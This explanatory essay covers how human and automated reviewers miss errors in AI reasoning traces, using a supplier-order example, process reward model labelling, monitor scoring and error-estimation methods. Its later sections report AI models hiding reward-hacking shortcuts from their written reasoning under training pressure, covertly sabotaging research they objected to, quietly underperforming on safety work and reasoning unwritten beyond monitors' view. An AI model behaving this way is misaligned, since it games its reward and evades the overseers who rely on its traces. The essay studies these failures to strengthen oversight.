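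On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The error spread between papers as an inherited error spreads between steps in a reasoning trace. A reader who took the first result for granted could have checked every line of a later paper without finding the cause. A formal proof containing the wrong sign would have failed verification.

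But the checker only confirms that the proof proves the formal statement. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's ordinary-language claim. The Xena post, as quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

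One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but not the headline result, according to the post. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily think the check covered the whole conjecture.

Xena also recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, because a model may exploit loopholes to get its proof accepted, and Lean's own checker has had a bug. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

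Formal checking would not by itself catch the error in the supplier trace. Suppose a model formally proves that B is the cheapest supplier that delivers within 10 days. The checker accepts the theorem because it is true, and can't detect that its statement contains the misread deadline. The reviewer has much less to check, though, because they compare one statement with the task instead of seven steps. If the theorem used "10 working days" and defined the term correctly, the proof would fail, because A meets that deadline for £960.

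## What missed errors mean for the oversight of AI

If a reviewer approves the supplier trace, the company overpays by £144. The harm grows if somebody then uses that verdict to train another model, score an automated monitor, or justify letting the agent place similar orders unchecked.

### Training on a missed error

Process supervision trains a model with feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of AI maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They trained a reward model on the resulting 800,000 labels, called PRM800K, and used it to pick the best of many solutions to a new problem. On recent maths and science exam questions, its picks were right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a reward model trained on final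 answers.

Their reward model scores a solution by multiplying together the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Suppose it has learned to give a correct step 0.98 and a step that drops a condition 0.10. The supplier trace then scores 0.10 × 0.98⁶, or 0.09. A correct trace with an eighth step, which converts ten working days into 14 calendar days, scores 0.98⁸, or 0.85. But if labellers have regularly marked opening steps that drop a condition as correct, step 1 of the supplier trace will also get 0.98. The faulty trace then scores 0.98⁷, or 0.87, which is higher than the correct trace's score because it has one fewer step.

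Marking the first error too late also harms the training of reward models. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first error, so if a labeller marks step 6 of the supplier trace as the first error, the misreading in step 1 enters the training data as a good step. Step 6 enters as a bad one, although it follows correctly from step 3. These labels train the reward model to give the mistake a high score and the valid inference a low one.

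How much missed errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. If labellers slip at random, a large dataset will contain many correct labels for similar steps, and these can outweigh the wrong ones. If nearly all labellers accept steps that drop a condition, the dataset will have too few correct labels for such steps to outweigh the wrong ones.

Recent work with automatic labels shows that a model can learn from noisy labels, but that the noise can be very harmful. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean. They labelled each ordinary-language step according to whether Lean accepted the formal version, and counted every step after the first failure as incorrect. When Claude Opus 5 audited 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels, it found an error in only one of the 52 labelled correct,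 but found none in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

Most of the disputed failures concerned the Lean code rather than the mathematics, so the researchers removed the categories responsible. But in each of the two largest categories they kept, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 supposedly faulty steps to be sound. Even so, a small model trained on these labels beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five tests, including *Hard2Verify* (73% against 63%). It lost on *PROCESSBENCH* (75 against 83). The two training sets also contain different kinds of mathematics, so the result doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones.

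The errors in *LeanPRM*'s labels are mostly sound steps marked wrong. Missed errors, where wrong steps are marked sound, are a bigger problem for a common method called Monte Carlo estimation. It labels a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking whether the continuations reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used eight continuations and counted a step as correct if even one succeeded. If a model recovers from a bad step only one time in ten, that step still has a 57% chance of being marked correct.

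Xie and colleagues used another model to look for continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled, and stopped counting those as successes. Then, during training, they revised labels that the reward model strongly disagreed with. The reward model's average score on *PROCESSBENCH* rose from 30 to 57.

Long traces make labelling harder for machines too. Yang and colleagues used Monte Carlo estimation with two different models to label the steps of 1,000 solutions. The two models' labels matched on 79% of steps, and less often in solutions with more steps. In a separate test on solutions in which the model could correct itself, 36% of the steps accepted by a reward model trained on PRM800K were wrong, compared with 15% for one trained on labels that allow for self-correction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the rule that one error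 makes a whole chain wrong, but acknowledges that the rule no longer holds once later steps can repair earlier ones.

An overall agreement rate can hide where the labels are worst. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on models that search for documents before answering, one AI model labelled the steps and Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning. The labellers had to judge whether reasoning added "new useful information", which is partly a matter of taste. Reasoning steps were only a tenth of the sample, so the low agreement on them barely affected the overall figure.

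People who check automatic labels do find mistakes. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a manual check of 450 step labels, in which the researchers corrected 46, or 10%. They were correcting existing labels rather than labeling from scratch, so they may have missed some plausible mistakes.

### Scoring monitors against human labels

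Researchers usually measure an automated monitor by comparing its flags with human labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are faulty, and the human labellers find 70 of them and raise no false alarms. Monitor A flags exactly the 100 faulty traces, while Monitor B flags only the 70 that the labellers found.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces really found | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
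| Measured detection rate | 100% | 100% |
| Measured false alarms | 30 | 0 |
| Flags counted as correct | 70% | 100% |

If monitors are scored against human reviewers' verdicts, a monitor that catches errors the reviewers missed can score lower than one that misses them too. A team choosing by score would then pick the monitor that misses the same errors as its own staff, and the verdicts of staff and monitor would seem to confirm each other.

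Misplaced labels also distort monitors' scores. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on when to stop an AI agent before it does harm, warns that if annotators place the harmful step too early, a monitor that intervenes at the right moment is scored as having missed it. If they place the label too late, a correct monitor appears to flag the error too early. For example, if the official label for the supplier trace were step 6, a monitor that correctly flagged step 1 would be scored as wrong about the location.

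One way to look for such problems is to examine cases where several good monitors all disagree with the label. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models on 200 labelled proofs, and all four disagreed with the label on the same 26. Those proofs may contain something that all four models find hard, or some of the labels may be wrong. Both cases are scored as the models' mistakes. A new reviewer who checked the 26 proofs without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts could tell the two cases apart. This check can't find errors that the labellers and all the monitors miss, because there is no disagreement to investigate.

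### Signing off an answer to the wrong question

A manager who approves the supplier order may write "cheapest supplier that meets the deadline", which is true for the deadline in the trace but not for the one in the task. A colleague who sees the manager's signature has less reason to check the task again, just as a reader of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts might have relied on the paper containing the sign error.

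Human review reduces the share of faulty runs, but it also changes which errors are left. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty: 60 misread the task and 40 contain an error visible in the text. A reviewer catches 80% of the visible errors and 10% of the misreadings, and rejects no sound runs. The reviewer then approves 962 runs, of which 62 are faulty, so the share of faulty runs falls from 10% to about 6%. But 54 of those 62 misread the task, which is 87% of the remaining errors, up from 60% before the review. Anyone who later samples approved runs for visible mistakes will find very few and may conclude that the process works well.

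Human approval is often the last stage of a larger system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. A reviewer who wrongly clears a flagged run overrides a correct warning. To make this less likely, the approval form could show the task's original wording, with a space directly below for the reviewer to state which question the AI's answer settles.

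### Estimating what reviewers missed

An organisation can measure its reviewers by planting known errors in sound traces and counting how many they catch. Lightman and colleagues used a similar test when hiring labellers, requiring at least 75% agreement on questions with known errors. A single pass mark can hide a consistent weakness, though, since a labeller could reach 75% while missing every error that comes from misreading the question.

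Planting errors at different positions and keeping a separate count for each position is more informative. In this invented example, reviewers also found 21 real errors in the same batch of traces. Dividing 21 by the catch rate gives an estimate of how many real errors the traces contained.

| Part of the trace | Planted errors caught | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
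| First third | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 | 12 |
| Middle third | 14 of 20 (70%) | 7 | 10 |
| Last third | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 | 10 |

The reviewers found the fewest real errors in the first third, although it is estimated to contain the most. Six of the 11 errors they seem to have missed are there. However, the 50% catch rate was measured on only 20 planted errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the first third might contain as few as nine real errors or as many as 20. The organisation would need about 93 planted errors at each position to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the catch rate from 70% to 50%.

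The estimate also assumes that people catch planted errors as often as real ones. Yeadon and colleagues doubted this, so they didn't plant any. A tester can reduce the difference by rewriting the later steps so that they follow from the planted error. The test should also include omissions, because people who catch most wrong multiplications may still overlook missing words. Recchia and colleagues provide some ready-made material in *FindTheFlaws*. For some of its datasets, they asked models to introduce flaws, which people then checked and sometimes rewrote.

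A catch should mean that the reviewer named the planted error, since someone can reject a faulty trace for the wrong reason.

Comparing two reviewers gives an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors in a long trace, Ben independently finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Anna's 12, or half. If he finds half of all errors, his 10 are half of the total, so the total is 20. The general formula is

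estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so an estimated four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers share. With five shared errors it would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17. Reviewers therefore need a rule for when two entries count as the same error. If Anna marks step 1 of the supplier trace and Ben marks step 3, they may have found one misreading or two separate faults. If a coordinator wrongly treated two of the six matches as different errors, the estimate would rise from 20 to 30.

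A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose two reviewers check a trace with 20 errors. Each has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy errors, but only a 20% chance of finding each of ten hard ones, which might be early misreadings. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, 8.5 of which the other also finds. Together they find 13.5, and the formula estimates a total of about 14, so they appear to have missed almost nothing. In fact 6.5 errors remain, and nearly all of them are hard ones. Keeping the reviewers apart does not solve this, because the example already assumes that they never spoke to each other.

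Planting errors in traces that two reviewers check can show whether the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses half of the planted early errors, and their misses are independent, about a quarter of those errors should get past both. If 40% get past both, the two-reviewer estimate of real early errors, which assumes independence, is probably too low.

### Spending limited review time

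Suppose a team has 40 hours to review 200 agent runs, each of which takes two hours to read. The team can read 20 runs in full or spend 12 minutes on each of the 200.

A random sample read in full is the better way to estimate how often runs go wrong, but 20 runs is a small sample. If the team finds no faulty runs in it, and its reviewers never miss one, the true share of faulty runs could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit). If reviewers catch only 60% of faulty runs, that limit rises to 23%. Sampling also leaves 180 runs unread, so it is a poor choice if any one of them could do serious damage.

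A mixed plan could catch more misreadings. Comparing the opening of each of the 200 runs with the task would take 16 hours and 40 minutes at five minutes per run, leaving enough time to read 11 randomly chosen runs in full. Reviewers could also fully read runs that end in something irreversible, such as a payment, before the agent acts.

Sampling individual steps is less promising. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the steps in a trace has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the first error, and may not recognise it without having read the task and the earlier steps.

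Some evidence supports giving the early part of a trace extra review time. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that when models re-examine a solution after reaching a candidate answer, they mostly confirm it rather than correct it, and that gains in accuracy come mainly from better first attempts. A reviewer therefore can't rely on later self-checks to have caught an early mistake. But the first attempt continues until the first candidate answer, which can come long after the opening lines. The rest of the trace also still needs review, since Ai and colleagues found that reasoning errors became more common in later steps.

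A second reading helps most if a different person does it, because someone who has already accepted a misread deadline is likely to accept it again. If two readers each have a 30% chance of spotting the error, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will catch it 51% of the time.

Reviewers could also restate the task before they open the trace. In the supplier case, they would write down 240 units, lowest cost and the latest acceptable delivery date. Writing the date is better than copying "10 working days" because reviewers have to count the weekends to work it out. They would then know when they read step 1 that the limit is 14 calendar days, so the rejection of a 13-day supplier in step 3 should look odd. This takes a minute or two and seems worth trying, though its effect on long traces is unmeasured.

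### Shortcuts that never reach the page

All of these methods assume that the error left some sign in the text, but many errors can leave none. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It measured reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

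Over the same run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the trace would have risen from 11 to 46. A reviewer who missed nothing in the traces could therefore have found 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. More time, a second reviewer or a better display would not have raised that limit, because the remaining shortcuts were not in the traces. Tests with planted errors wouldn't reveal the limit, because the tester writes those errors into the trace.

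This was a small run that was not part of any production model. But Google also did a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the written reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them.

Reviewers can still look for shortcuts in the work itself, such as code that returns an expected test result without computing it. Problems are harder to catch when the model's actions also look innocent, as when a model quietly puts less effort into safety research.

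### The dispute over relying on traces

Those who favour reading traces mostly defend it as one layer of oversight among several. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper in which Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping models' reasoning legible to monitors. Yeadon and colleagues add that nobody proposes such monitoring as a complete solution, and that its value depends on how far overseers can rely on it.

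One argument for traces is that a model's actions alone often don't show why it failed. In a 2026 study of models that covertly sabotaged research they objected to, Anthropic points out that a model that failed to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that noticed it and went ahead. The researchers used the models' reasoning to help distinguish these cases, but "cautiously", since it may not be faithful. They also looked at what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. If the purchasing assistant had written that it was ignoring the word "working" because supplier B was easier to deal with, that admission would be useful even if most such decisions go unrecorded.

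Palod and colleagues are among the critics who doubt that reading traces improves people's judgement. They found that raw traces did not help people reject wrong answers, which is a reason not to ask untrained reviewers to approve work based on its reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, which is also when a trace would be most valuable.

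Another objection to human review is the cost of expert labour. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that checking AI-written proofs is becoming a bottleneck, and they prefer a method whose difficulty can increase as models improve, without depending on the supply of experts. Their argument is persuasive for mathematics, but a purchase or a research plan often has no formal statement to check against, so somebody has to read the task.

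Both sides must account for models that can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes. A model could misread a problem or make a bad inference during that much unwritten reasoning, and only the result of the error would appear in the trace.

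In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. They do not recommend giving up on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

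The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they often have different uses of traces in mind. An explicit sign of trouble in a trace is a good reason to investigate, however unreliable traces are in general, but the absence of such a sign is a much weaker reason to approve. It becomes weaker still as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An organisation can therefore keep reading traces for warnings while basing its approvals on things it can check separately, such as the supplier's quote, the calendar and the original wording of the task.
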